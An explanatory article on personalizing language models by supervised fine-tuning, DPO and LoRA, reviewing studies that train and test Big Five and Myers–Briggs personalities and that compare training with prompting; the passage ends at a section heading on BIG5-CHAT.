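# Personalizing Language Models by Fine-Tuning: Supervised Training and Direct Preference Optimization on Personality and User Data

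## How a model is trained on personality and user data

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine these probabilities. Developers set the weights by training the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer in a way most people find helpful. The finished model answers everyone in roughly the same manner.

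Personalization means changing that manner, either to give the model a particular personality or to fit it to a particular person. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the demand with two users who ask the same question about gene editing. One wants clinical efficacy figures and a discussion of off-target effects, while the other wants to hear that gene editing works like an eraser for mistakes in DNA, so an answer pitched between the two would suit neither.

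Tuning-based personalization changes the model's weights or adds new ones. Its two main training methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response. Tuning-free personalization keeps the weights fixed and uses the prompt, retrieved records of the user, or adjustments to the model's internal activity during generation. Most of the experiments used open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, largely because researchers need access to a model's weights to retrain or steer it.

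### Three aims that need different data

Papers on personalization pursue at least three aims, and often run them together.

A developer may want a model with a particular personality, such as a cheerful, blunt or anxious one, which need not be based on a real person. The training data are texts labeled with a personality trait. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a review of personality in language models, describes dialogues that express a specified trait and question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote with guidance from psychology. It also describes a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-3 directly on questionnaire items, with answers that expressed high agreeableness and low neuroticism.

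Imitating a particular person is a different task, in which the data are that person's own writings (emails, essays, reviews, posts) or questionnaire answers. The model succeeds when its output matches what the person wrote or chose. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024) write in *Personalization of Large Language Models* that researchers usually check this by comparing generated text with the user's real text, using measures of word overlap such as ROUGE, and that datasets with good user-written text are scarce.

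The remaining aim is to give users the answers they prefer. For this, a developer needs each user's judgments, such as which of two responses they picked, how they edited a draft, and what they have said they want. Demographic details and reading habits can serve as weaker clues. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the aim with a reward $r(x, y, u)$, which measures how well response $y$ to prompt $x$ satisfies user $u$. Ordinary training leaves out $u$. Guan and colleagues describe a simple way to include it. The developer assigns the user a stance between −1 and 1 on each of several dimensions, such as length or technical detail, and rates each response on the same dimensions. The reward is the sum of stance times rating across the dimensions. Most studies hold the stances fixed, although the same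 user may want professional answers to technical questions and warmth in casual talk.

Imitating a user can differ from giving the user what they prefer. Someone who types curt, misspelled messages does not usually want curt, misspelled replies, and an anxious person may not find an anxious adviser helpful. Xie and colleagues insist on this distinction and criticize earlier surveys for ignoring it, but they also describe cases where the two aims overlap. In product reviews and recommendations, users' behaviour reflects what they like, so predicting it better improves the service. A chosen persona can also serve a whole group, as when a model plays a teacher for students.

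Feedback from real users is expensive, so many preference datasets use language models to simulate users. How well a method's score on such a dataset predicts real users' satisfaction depends on how accurate the simulation is. The PRISM dataset is an exception, with 8,011 live conversations from about 1,500 real people in 75 countries.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish fitting a model to one user from fitting it to a persona that represents a group of similar users. Fitting to one user is more exact, but it requires enough data from that user, and most users supply very little.

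### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT continues the kind of training that produced the model in the first place, on a smaller and more deliberate set of examples. Each example is a prompt with a response worth copying. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained, $D$ is the dataset, $x$ is the prompt, and $y$ is the example response, which has $|y|$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the response tokens before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y_t$ given the prompt and the preceding response tokens. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) omit the minus sign and maximize the sum.

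Every token in the example adds to the loss, and less probable tokens add more. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Once training has raised that probability to 0.5, the same token adds 0.69. A word that expresses the trait adds the same amount as a comma with the same probability.

### Direct preference optimization

SFT learns only from good answers, while DPO also uses the worse answer in each preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect comparisons between responses and fit a separate reward model that predicts which response people will prefer. They then train the language model by trial and error to earn high reward while staying close to the original model.

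The shortcut rests on a piece of algebra. Suppose each response has a reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. RLHF looks for the model with the highest expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. This problem has an exact solution, and rearranging the solution expresses the reward through the model itself:

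$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\,\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\bigr]$$

The term $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it very expensive to estimate. It depends only on the prompt, however, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and vanishes when one reward is subtracted from the other. What is left contains no separate reward model, and training can minimize it directly:

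$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio of a response, which compares its probability under the model in training with its probability under the reference model:

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The dataset $D$ now contains triples of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ ("win") and a rejected response $y_l$ ("lose"), and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before DPO began, usually after SFT. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities.

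Some responses are probable before DPO begins because they are short or use common phrases. Dividing by the reference model's probability corrects for this, so that only the change since the beginning of DPO counts. The constant $\beta$ determines how much a given change counts.

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected response by 1 nat. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, so the chosen response is now about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as probable. The margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$, is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen response is then $\sigma(0.3)$ = 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. Before training, the model was identical to the reference model, so both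 log-ratios were zero, the preference probability was 0.5, and the loss was 0.693.

The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model must move from the reference to reach a given preference probability. A probability of 0.9, for example, requires a margin of about 2.2, so the two log-ratios must differ by 22 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 4.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the model currently ranks the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.43 in the example above, and close to zero once the margin is large, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly soon have little effect on training. When they removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

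The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 1 nat and the rejected response's by 4, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss still 0.554. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making the chosen response less probable than it was.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed RLHF at sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue. The experiments did not involve personality, but DPO's simplicity made it attractive for personality work. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage, and that training is more stable. Researchers have since adapted DPO to individual users, who supply few preference pairs and often disagree with one another.

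### What one pair about extraversion teaches

A prompt might be "How would you spend a free Saturday?" The chosen response would be "I'd call everyone I know and throw a barbecue!" and the rejected one would be "I'd stay home with a book and switch my phone off."

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains only on the sociable answer, about a barbecue, and discards the quiet one, about a book. Training raises the probability of every token in the sociable answer, so the model also learns incidental features such as its length, its exclamation mark and the mention of a barbecue. The quiet answer becomes somewhat less likely only because probabilities must sum to one, since the loss doesn't specifically penalize it. Over many examples, the incidental features should average out and leave the sociability, but only if the examples are varied enough.

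DPO trains the model on the difference between the two answers. Both open with "I'd" after the same prompt, so the contributions of those tokens cancel exactly, and the training signal begins where the answers diverge, at "call" and "stay". This contrast seems to teach extraversion better because it covers both what to do and what to stop doing, but it also includes the exclamation mark. If nearly all the extraverted answers in a dataset end with one and the introverted answers do not, the model can lower the loss a good deal by learning punctuation. Matching the pairs in topic, length and tone reduces this problem but takes more work.

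### LoRA adapters

SFT and DPO each specify a loss, but not which weights to change to reduce it. Changing all of them takes a lot of memory and produces a new full-sized model every time, so most personality experiments train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead.

Much of a language model consists of large matrices that multiply the signal passing through a layer. Hu and colleagues freeze each original matrix $W_0$ and train only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. Before training, $A$ holds random numbers and $B$ holds zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the adapted model is identical to the original.

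An adapter has far fewer weights than the matrix it modifies. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number as the adapter's rank times the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 weights, or one for every 256 in the original. However, the change this adapter makes to the layer's output is always a mixture of the same eight directions, whatever the input.

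Hu and colleagues found that adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3 and three smaller models, and that a rank of one or two could be enough. They tested tasks such as classification, summarization and turning questions into database queries, so their results do not establish whether a rank of eight is enough to capture a personality. In one GPT-3 setup, the file of trained weights shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, which matters most when each user has separate weights. An operator can swap one adapter for another, or add the product $BA$ to the original matrix so that the model runs no slower than before. If DPO training starts from the original weights, the model without its adapter serves as the reference model, so no second copy is needed in memory.

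### Traits, types and questionnaires

Most of this research takes its description of personality from psychology, most often from the Big Five, which are five dimensions on which people differ by degree: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists identified them largely by studying language, on the hypothesis that people develop words for the differences they care about. Pairs of adjectives therefore mark the two ends of each dimension: "uncreative" and "creative" for openness, "irresponsible" and "responsible" for conscientiousness, "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, "uncooperative" and "cooperative" for agreeableness, and "easygoing" and "anxious" for neuroticism.

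The Myers–Briggs Type Indicator instead sorts people into 16 types, with labels such as INTJ and ESFP, based on four either-or scales (extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, judging or perceiving). It is hugely popular but has weak scientific support. Scores on each scale cluster in the middle, so the cut-off puts people who are nearly alike into different categories. Between 39% and 76% of people get a different type when they retake the test after five weeks, and types predict job performance poorly. The scales overlap with four of the Big Five traits, but none corresponds to neuroticism. The types are convenient for model training because 16 labels make it simple to sort data. A model that has learned to write like an "INTJ" has learned a recognizable style of text, whether or not the type is a valid category for people.

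The experiments repeatedly use two Big Five questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the IPIP-NEO has 300. A person rates each item on a five-point scale, and the ratings for each trait combine into a score.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave both questionnaires to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Each prompt contained a few lines of invented biography followed by one item. The researchers recorded which of the five points on the answer scale the model assigned the highest probability, instead of having it write an answer. Each model completed the questionnaires 1,250 times, once for every combination of 50 biographies, five wordings of the instructions and five wordings of the answer scale.

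They then tested whether the scores were consistent in the way human scores are. They measured internal consistency, which approaches 1 when items about the same trait rise and fall together. Flan-PaLM 62B, a model with instruction training, averaged in the middle to high 0.90s, while the corresponding base model ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. They also checked whether the two questionnaires agreed. The correlation between them was zero for the base version of Llama 2 70B, about 0.8 for the chat version, and 0.90 for GPT-4o. Larger models with instruction training did best throughout. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

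The variation between "respondents" in these results came from the biographies and wordings in the prompts. The statistics therefore measure how coherently one model answers a questionnaire as many briefly described characters. A model could do this very well without a stable personality of its own, so the results don't show that models have stable personalities, though they are sometimes interpreted that way.

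Other groups found less coherence. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) compared models without a persona to 1,015,342 people who had taken a 50-item test online. The models tended to agree both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. On an updated version of the BFI, items related to traits differently in models than in people, so a score of 4 on extraversion does not mean the same thing for both. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews further evidence of this kind, including two studies from 2024. Gupta and colleagues found that reordering the options or paraphrasing the prompt could produce nearly opposite profiles from one model. Salecha and colleagues found that answers drift towards the socially desirable end, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as a model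 works through more items and the text looks more like a test.

Whether the scores predict a model's behaviour is a separate question, and may be the more important one for training experiments. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), which gave the BFI to 12 open models, found a gap between self-report and behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models to find out why, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 235B. They measured risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, and kept the questionnaire in the same conversation as the task, which should favour consistency. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a behaviour, three were statistically significant, and only one of those was in the direction psychology predicts.

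Broad traits are weak predictors of specific acts in people too, with correlations that seldom exceed 0.20. A link that small could easily be missed in one model on one task, but it did not appear when the models were pooled either. The strongest pooled correlations for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty were 0.06 to 0.07, and none differed reliably from zero. Questions about the model's intentions in the specific task predicted the same three behaviours much better, with an average correlation of 0.40. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, that link held for some behaviours but fell sharply for sycophancy.

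When a study reports that training raised a model's extraversion score, the safest conclusion is that the model's self-descriptions changed. The conclusion has to be narrower still if the training data contained questionnaire items, as in Li's experiment with GPT-3, because the test then resembles the training data. Ratings of free text and measures of behaviour are stronger evidence than questionnaire scores.

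### Methods that need no training

The simplest way to personalize a model without tuning it is to state the personality or the user's preferences in a prompt. This is often the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation. Serapio-García and colleagues wrote such prompts using 104 adjectives and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". In 11 of 12 models, the questionnaire scores closely followed the requested level.

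A prompt can also contain examples, such as answers that display a trait or passages that the user wrote, and the model imitates them.

Retrieval selects the examples automatically. A search component finds the items in the user's stored history that are most relevant to the current request and adds them to the prompt.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, for instance by subtracting the average activations on introverted text from those on extraverted text. They then add a multiple of that direction to the activations as the model generates text. Finding the direction can itself involve training, and surveys classify such work differently. Xie and colleagues list steering vectors learned for each user among the training methods, while others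 count the same work as tuning-free. Steering is tuning-free if the term means that the model's weights don't change.

### The common view, and what "robust" means

Training is widely considered more dependable than prompting, but more expensive. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) broadly share this view in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*. They describe tuning-free methods as simple but inconsistent, and note that these methods add computation to every request. They consider SFT and DPO more robust, but say that these methods often copy only surface style or handle only single exchanges.

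Their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, partly support this view. They compared plain questions, prompts with examples, prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and SFT on two benchmarks. They built one, DeepPref, and also used it as a source of training data. Another group built the other, PrefEval. On both, a language model judged whether responses respected the user's stated preferences. People also rated some of the methods in ten-turn conversations.

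| Method | DeepPref, preferences followed | PrefEval, preferences followed | Human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23.0% | 37.5% | – |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.7% | 56.3% | – |
| Step-by-step prompt | 59.7% | 62.5% | 3.72 |
| SFT | 83.3% | 66.9% | 3.68 |

SFT leads the best prompt by almost 24 points on DeepPref and about 4 on PrefEval, but has no lead in the human ratings. On PrefEval it also produced somewhat more misleading suggestions than the step-by-step prompt (24.7% against 20.3%). The advantage of training seems to shrink as tests differ more from the original benchmark, though a single 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for a general rule. Wen and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Mao and colleagues in which prompting beat fine-tuning on most measures of personality with the same models.

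Part of the difficulty is that "robust" can mean several things. A trait may be robust to rewording, so that it keeps its strength when someone paraphrases the question or reorders the options. It may be robust to opposing instructions, so that a model trained to be agreeable stays agreeable when a prompt tells it to be rude. It may be robust to conversational drift, so that it lasts through long exchanges in which the topic or the user's tone pushes the model toward different behavior. It may also be robust to further training, so that it remains after developers fine-tune the model again for another purpose.

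There is no reason to expect one method to be best on all four. A trait trained into the weights remains when a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, whereas an early prompt can be lost. Later training may overwrite those weights, but a prompt can be pasted into the new model. Resistance to opposing instructions is not clearly a virtue, since a user who asks a cheerful model to be serious for a moment would probably want it to comply.

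## Training models to a Myers–Briggs type and testing them with opposite instructions

Cui, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Mindset*, trained language models to express each of the 16 Myers–Briggs types, because prompts alone had often failed to give a model a stable personality. They built two kinds of training data. The first kind, the behaviour datasets, starts from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. For each instruction, ChatGPT chose which of the four Myers–Briggs scales fitted it best, then wrote one answer for each end of that scale, such as a "thinking" answer and a "feeling" answer.

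The self-awareness datasets pair questions about personality with answers in which the model describes itself as one of the 16 types. Cui and colleagues reasoned that a model might behave like an INFP without being able to describe itself as one, much as children often have only a vague idea of their own character.

To make an INFP model (introverted, intuitive, feeling, perceiving), they first ran SFT on the behaviour data for those four traits, then on the INFP self-descriptions. Finally, they ran DPO on the paired answers, with, for example, the feeling answer as the chosen response and the thinking answer as the rejected one. They used LoRA adapters for all of this training, so an operator can turn an INFP model into an INTJ model by swapping adapters.

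The evaluation was much less thorough than the method. Cui and colleagues gave each model a Myers–Briggs questionnaire, with some items reworded so that small models could follow them, and published charts in which the models matched their assigned types. They reported no overall success rate and no scores for prompted models. The charts show models after the two stages of SFT, so it is unclear what DPO added. The self-awareness data also consist of questions about personality, like the questionnaire, so a model could do well by having learned its own label. The researchers call the questionnaire results only a reference point.

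### Prompts compared with three kinds of training

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Extroversion or Introversion?*, supplied the missing comparison. They tried four ways of giving a personality to Llama2-chat-13B, Qwen-chat-7B and ChatGLM2-6B, all released in 2023:

- Continued pretraining trained the model on online posts that carried personality labels, with no questions or answers.
- SFT used 2,500 question-and-answer examples per trait. GPT-3.5 wrote questions that separate the two ends of a scale, then answered them in character. For a whole type, the researchers combined the data for its four traits, which made 10,000 examples.
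- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) built its reward model from 20,000 pairs of opposed answers per trait. Despite the name, language models wrote the answers in character, so no human judged them.
- Prompts described the trait or type and told the model to play it, either in the system prompt or in the user's message.

The test had 200 Myers–Briggs items, 50 for each scale. A model rated each item from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged over five wordings of the instructions. They then converted the points into percentages, so a model with 137 points for extraversion and 67 for introversion counts as 67% extraverted.

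They used two main measures. Efficacy is the rise in the target trait's share, in percentage points. The success rate is the proportion of traits whose share rose and ended above 50%. For a whole type, efficacy is the average over its four traits, and success requires all four traits to meet both conditions.

Prompts had the highest efficacy in five of six comparisons (three models, each tested on single traits and on whole types). SFT beat RLHF in five of six, and continued pretraining came last, although for single traits it used about 80 times as many tokens as SFT. The researchers suggest that even this was too little to change the mixture of personalities the model had learned in its original training. They attribute RLHF's weaker results to the small size of the models. That explanation is not entirely convincing, since the reward models for Llama2 picked the in-character answer 99.8%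 of the time.

The next table gives the results for the two models that accept a system prompt. The shift is the average efficacy for single traits, in percentage points.

| Method | Llama2, shift | Llama2, types induced | Qwen, shift | Qwen, types induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.3 | 16 of 16 | 12.4 | 15 of 16 |
| System prompt | 22.3 | 14 of 16 | 9.7 | 0 of 16 |
| User prompt | 22.4 | 14 of 16 | 22.3 | 12 of 16 |
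| SFT and system prompt | 23.6 | 16 of 16 | 19.6 | 14 of 16 |
| SFT and user prompt | 24.8 | 15 of 16 | 24.9 | 16 of 16 |

A user prompt moved the scores further than SFT did, yet SFT induced more types. This can happen because a large shift on one trait cannot make up for a small shift on another. Suppose a model starts at 40% on all four target traits. Shifts of 30, 25, 20 and 5 points average 20, but the model misses the type because the last trait reaches only 45%. A shift of 12 points on every trait has a lower average, but it brings all four traits to 52% and induces the type. SFT's shifts were probably smaller and more even. Chen and colleagues briefly guess that the results differ because the training data and the prompts give the model different verbal cues.

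The two ends of a scale always add up to 100%, so the eight traits average 50% in the original model. SFT on Llama2 therefore raised the target trait from 50% to about 65% on average, and prompts raised it to about 72%. Both are fairly mild leanings, and a result can count as a "success" with an even milder one.

### Asking for the opposite personality

Chen and colleagues then tested how robust these personalities were to opposing instructions. They gave a model a personality by SFT or a system prompt, then added a user prompt that asked for the opposite. For example, a model trained as an ENTJ would be told to be an ISFP before it answered the questionnaire. They counted how often the opposite personality appeared, so a lower count means the original personality was more robust. This comparison excludes ChatGLM2 because it has no system prompt.

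| Source of the original personality | Llama2, opposite traits induced | Llama2, opposite types induced | Qwen, opposite traits induced | Qwen, opposite types induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 7 of 8 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 8 | 10 of 16 |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 2 of 16 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 16 |
| SFT and system prompt | 1 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 16 |

For Qwen, the large gap between SFT and system prompting mostly reflects how little the system prompt affected the model. The user prompt induced the opposite type in 62.5% of cases against a system prompt, and in none against SFT. But the system prompt had not induced a single whole type on its own, and adding a contrary one only reduced the number of types that user prompts induced from 12 of 16 to 10.

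Llama2 is a fairer test because its system prompt had worked for 14 of 16 types, and its results are mixed. SFT was clearly better at preventing whole types from flipping (2 flipped, against 8 with the system prompt), but it was no better for single traits. The user prompt overturned all eight trained traits and seven of the eight prompted ones, and the average shift towards the opposite trait was nearly the same (9.2 points against 9.6).

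Even the result for whole types is weaker than it first appears, because SFT was better at blocking the opposite type than at preserving the trained one. When a user prompt opposed Llama2's trained types, the opposite traits averaged about 53%, so the model ended up close to neutral, leaning slightly away from its training. Few types flipped completely because that requires all four traits to cross 50%. In Qwen the opposite traits averaged about 47%, so the trained traits remained slightly stronger.

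Combining fine-tuning with a supporting prompt resisted opposite instructions best. Chen and colleagues call this method prompt induction post supervised fine-tuning. When they gave the trained model a system prompt naming the personality it was trained on, an opposing user prompt overturned one trait in eight on each model and no whole types. The original trait kept an average share of about 59% on Llama2 and 62% on Qwen. The combination also had the highest efficacy without opposition, provided that the supporting prompt was in the user's message. The opposition test favors the combination because a single contrary instruction has to overcome both the training and a prompt, but the arrangement is realistic for a developer who controls the weights and the system prompt.

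### SFT, DPO and the balance of traits in the data

Neither of these experiments isolates the effect of DPO. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with SFT using TRAIT, a new test in which a model chooses an action in a situation instead of describing itself.

TRAIT builds on 71 items from the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 descriptions of personality, then combined them with everyday situations from a database of common-sense knowledge to make 8,000 questions, including one about how to spend time at a country fair. Each question has four options, two that suit a person high in the trait and two that suit a person low in it. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it gives its highest probability to a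 "high" option. In a sample of 200, two psychology professionals correctly identified whether an option was high or low 97.5% of the time. When models could answer freely, they refused about 3% of TRAIT questions, compared with roughly half of the items on the older questionnaires.

Lee and colleagues gave the test to three versions of one model: Llama2-7B before any instruction training, Tulu2-7B after SFT, and the same Tulu2 model after DPO. The SFT and DPO were general training for a helpful assistant and did not target personality.

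| Trait | Change after SFT | Further change after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | +2.7 |
| Openness | −8.2 | −0.1 |
| Psychopathy | −49.8 | −1.4 |
| Machiavellianism | −35.4 | +0.6 |
| Narcissism | −37.7 | +0.2 |

Lee and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker effect on personality to its training data rather than to the method. They trained a classifier to label text as high or low in each trait and ran it on both training sets. The SFT data leaned high or low on each trait, and for seven of the eight traits the model's score moved in the same direction. In the DPO data, the chosen and rejected responses had almost the same balance of traits, so the model could learn almost nothing about personality from comparing them.

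This explanation is plausible, but the figures only partly support it. The balance of the SFT data predicts the direction of a change much better than its size. By the classifier's measure, the data leaned far more strongly on openness than on any other trait, yet openness changed least. Machiavellianism fell by 35 points, although the data barely leaned either way on it. Much of the SFT effect may come from turning a raw text predictor into a polite assistant.

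DPO's effect is sometimes large. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of Mistral-7B after SFT, and Zephyr-7B, which was made by applying DPO to that version. SFT had raised neuroticism by only about 5 points, and DPO then raised it from 23.1 to 40.0.

The *Machine Mindset* data test the method better because their pairs deliberately differ in personality. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,159 of these pairs to train "thinking" and "feeling" versions of four Llama and Qwen models from 2024, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using DPO without SFT first. DPO towards feeling raised the share of feeling answers on a 46-item questionnaire by 9 to 20 percentage points, so DPO can train a personality when the pairs contain one. Prompts again had a larger effect, raising the share by 30 to 48 points in the three models for which the paper reports it.

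### From multiple-choice answers to behaviour

All of these scores come from models choosing among fixed options, and in Chen's experiment the training resembled the test. For example, one SFT question offers a choice between "a wide circle of acquaintances" and a few deep relationships, and one test item is "You enjoy having a wide social circle." TRAIT has less of this problem because it describes concrete situations, but choosing advice from a list is still different from acting on it.

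*The Personality Illusion* provides direct evidence that a model's self-reported personality can change without its behaviour changing. Prompts that described an agreeable persona strongly raised models' self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on sycophancy, which the researchers measured by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. The experiment used prompts rather than training, so trained models might behave differently.

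Liu and colleagues looked for such a difference by giving their trained models tasks that do not mention personality. In one, the model saw one result from machine A and three from machine B, then chose which to play. The original Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-tested machine 74% of the time, the thinking version 84%, and the feeling version 31%. In film recommendation dialogues, the feeling version of the same model asked for more information in 75% of its responses, against 6% for the thinking version. These gaps are some of the largest and come from one of the two smallest models, but the feeling version asked more questions in all four models.

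DPO on personality data does change the models' choices, but it is less clear that these choices express the trait. Feeling, in this sense, means deciding by empathy and personal values, which doesn't imply a preference for well-tested machines. ChatGPT may have written the feeling answers in a more cautious or inquisitive style, and the models may have learned that style along with the trait.

The researchers also repeated the opposite-instruction test on these tasks, giving the feeling model a thinking prompt and the thinking model a feeling prompt. Across 138 comparisons, 73.9% of the shifts produced by training kept their direction and the rest reversed. Liu and colleagues conclude that trained tendencies persist, but their criterion is lenient. A shift counts as retained even if very little of it is left, and about half would count as retained by chance alone.

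In the machine task, the feeling model chose the less-tested machine 66% of the time with a thinking prompt, so its distance from the original model shrank from 43 points to 8. The trained effect counts as retained. A better comparison is with the original model under the same prompt, which chose that machine 79% of the time, so training still made a difference of 12 points. On a set of lottery choices, the trained effect reversed. The feeling model chose the riskier option 70% of the time without a prompt and 24% with one, while the original model chose it 55% of the time.

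Free conversation is harder still, and training has not always helped there. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, using about 582,000 forum posts and lines of dialogue with Myers–Briggs labels. They then prompted the trained and original models to play particular types in conversations about a team meeting, disaster relief and a dispute over face masks. Three other language models read the conversations and guessed each speaker's type.

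The judges identified the intended type more often in conversations by the original models than in those by the fine-tuned ones. For Ministral, their accuracy on extraversion or introversion fell from 60% to 46% or 45%, depending on the size of the adapter, worse than guessing. On thinking or feeling, it fell from 82% to 74% or 73%. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the judges often disagreed with one another, and on sensing or intuition they agreed little more than chance would predict. Still, the result goes against Chen's finding that SFT and a prompt work better together than a prompt alone.

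The training data may account for much of the conflict. For SFT, Chen trained a separate adapter for each trait or type on answers written to bring out one end of a scale. Krabbe and Shi trained one adapter on all the types at once, mostly on posts in which the writer's personality may barely show. A classifier labeled the dialogue in their data. Similar posts were also the least effective material in Chen's comparison, which used them for continued pretraining. Krabbe and Shi noticed social media style in their results, such as a speaker in a work setting signing off with "Love you lots!"

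The age and size of the models matter too. Chen and colleagues trained no model above 13 billion parameters. When they tried prompts alone on Llama2 and Qwen models of several sizes, the larger ones generally played the requested personality better. Lee and colleagues saw a similar gap on TRAIT, where prompts for high or low traits scored 95 out of 100 on average with GPT-4 and 73 with Llama2-7B-chat. Prompts may therefore have done poorly in these early comparisons partly because the models were weak. Later experiments, such as those in *Open Character Training*, judge free text and directly ask trained models to drop their character.

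## BIG5-CHAT: training on how people with different traits write

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used real people's posts to steer a language model while it wrote dialogues, then trained other models on the dialogues. They wanted training data that showed each trait clearly and was also based on how real people write. Answers that a model writes in character show the trait clearly, but only as a model portrays it. Krabbe and Shi's results suggest that real posts, though authentic, may teach a model little about personality.

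They also wanted to avoid a circular test. Many personality prompts borrow statements from questionnaires, such as "You are the life of the party", and researchers then measure the result with similar questionnaires. A high extraversion score may then show only that the model repeated the prompt. Li and colleagues add that such statements make little sense for a model that handles only text. But a model can write, and personality affects how people write. In Yarkoni's 2010 study of bloggers, extraverts used more words like "friends" and "drinking", conscientious people swore less, and neurotic people wrote more about anxiety, sadness and anger.

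### From Facebook posts to 100,000 dialogues

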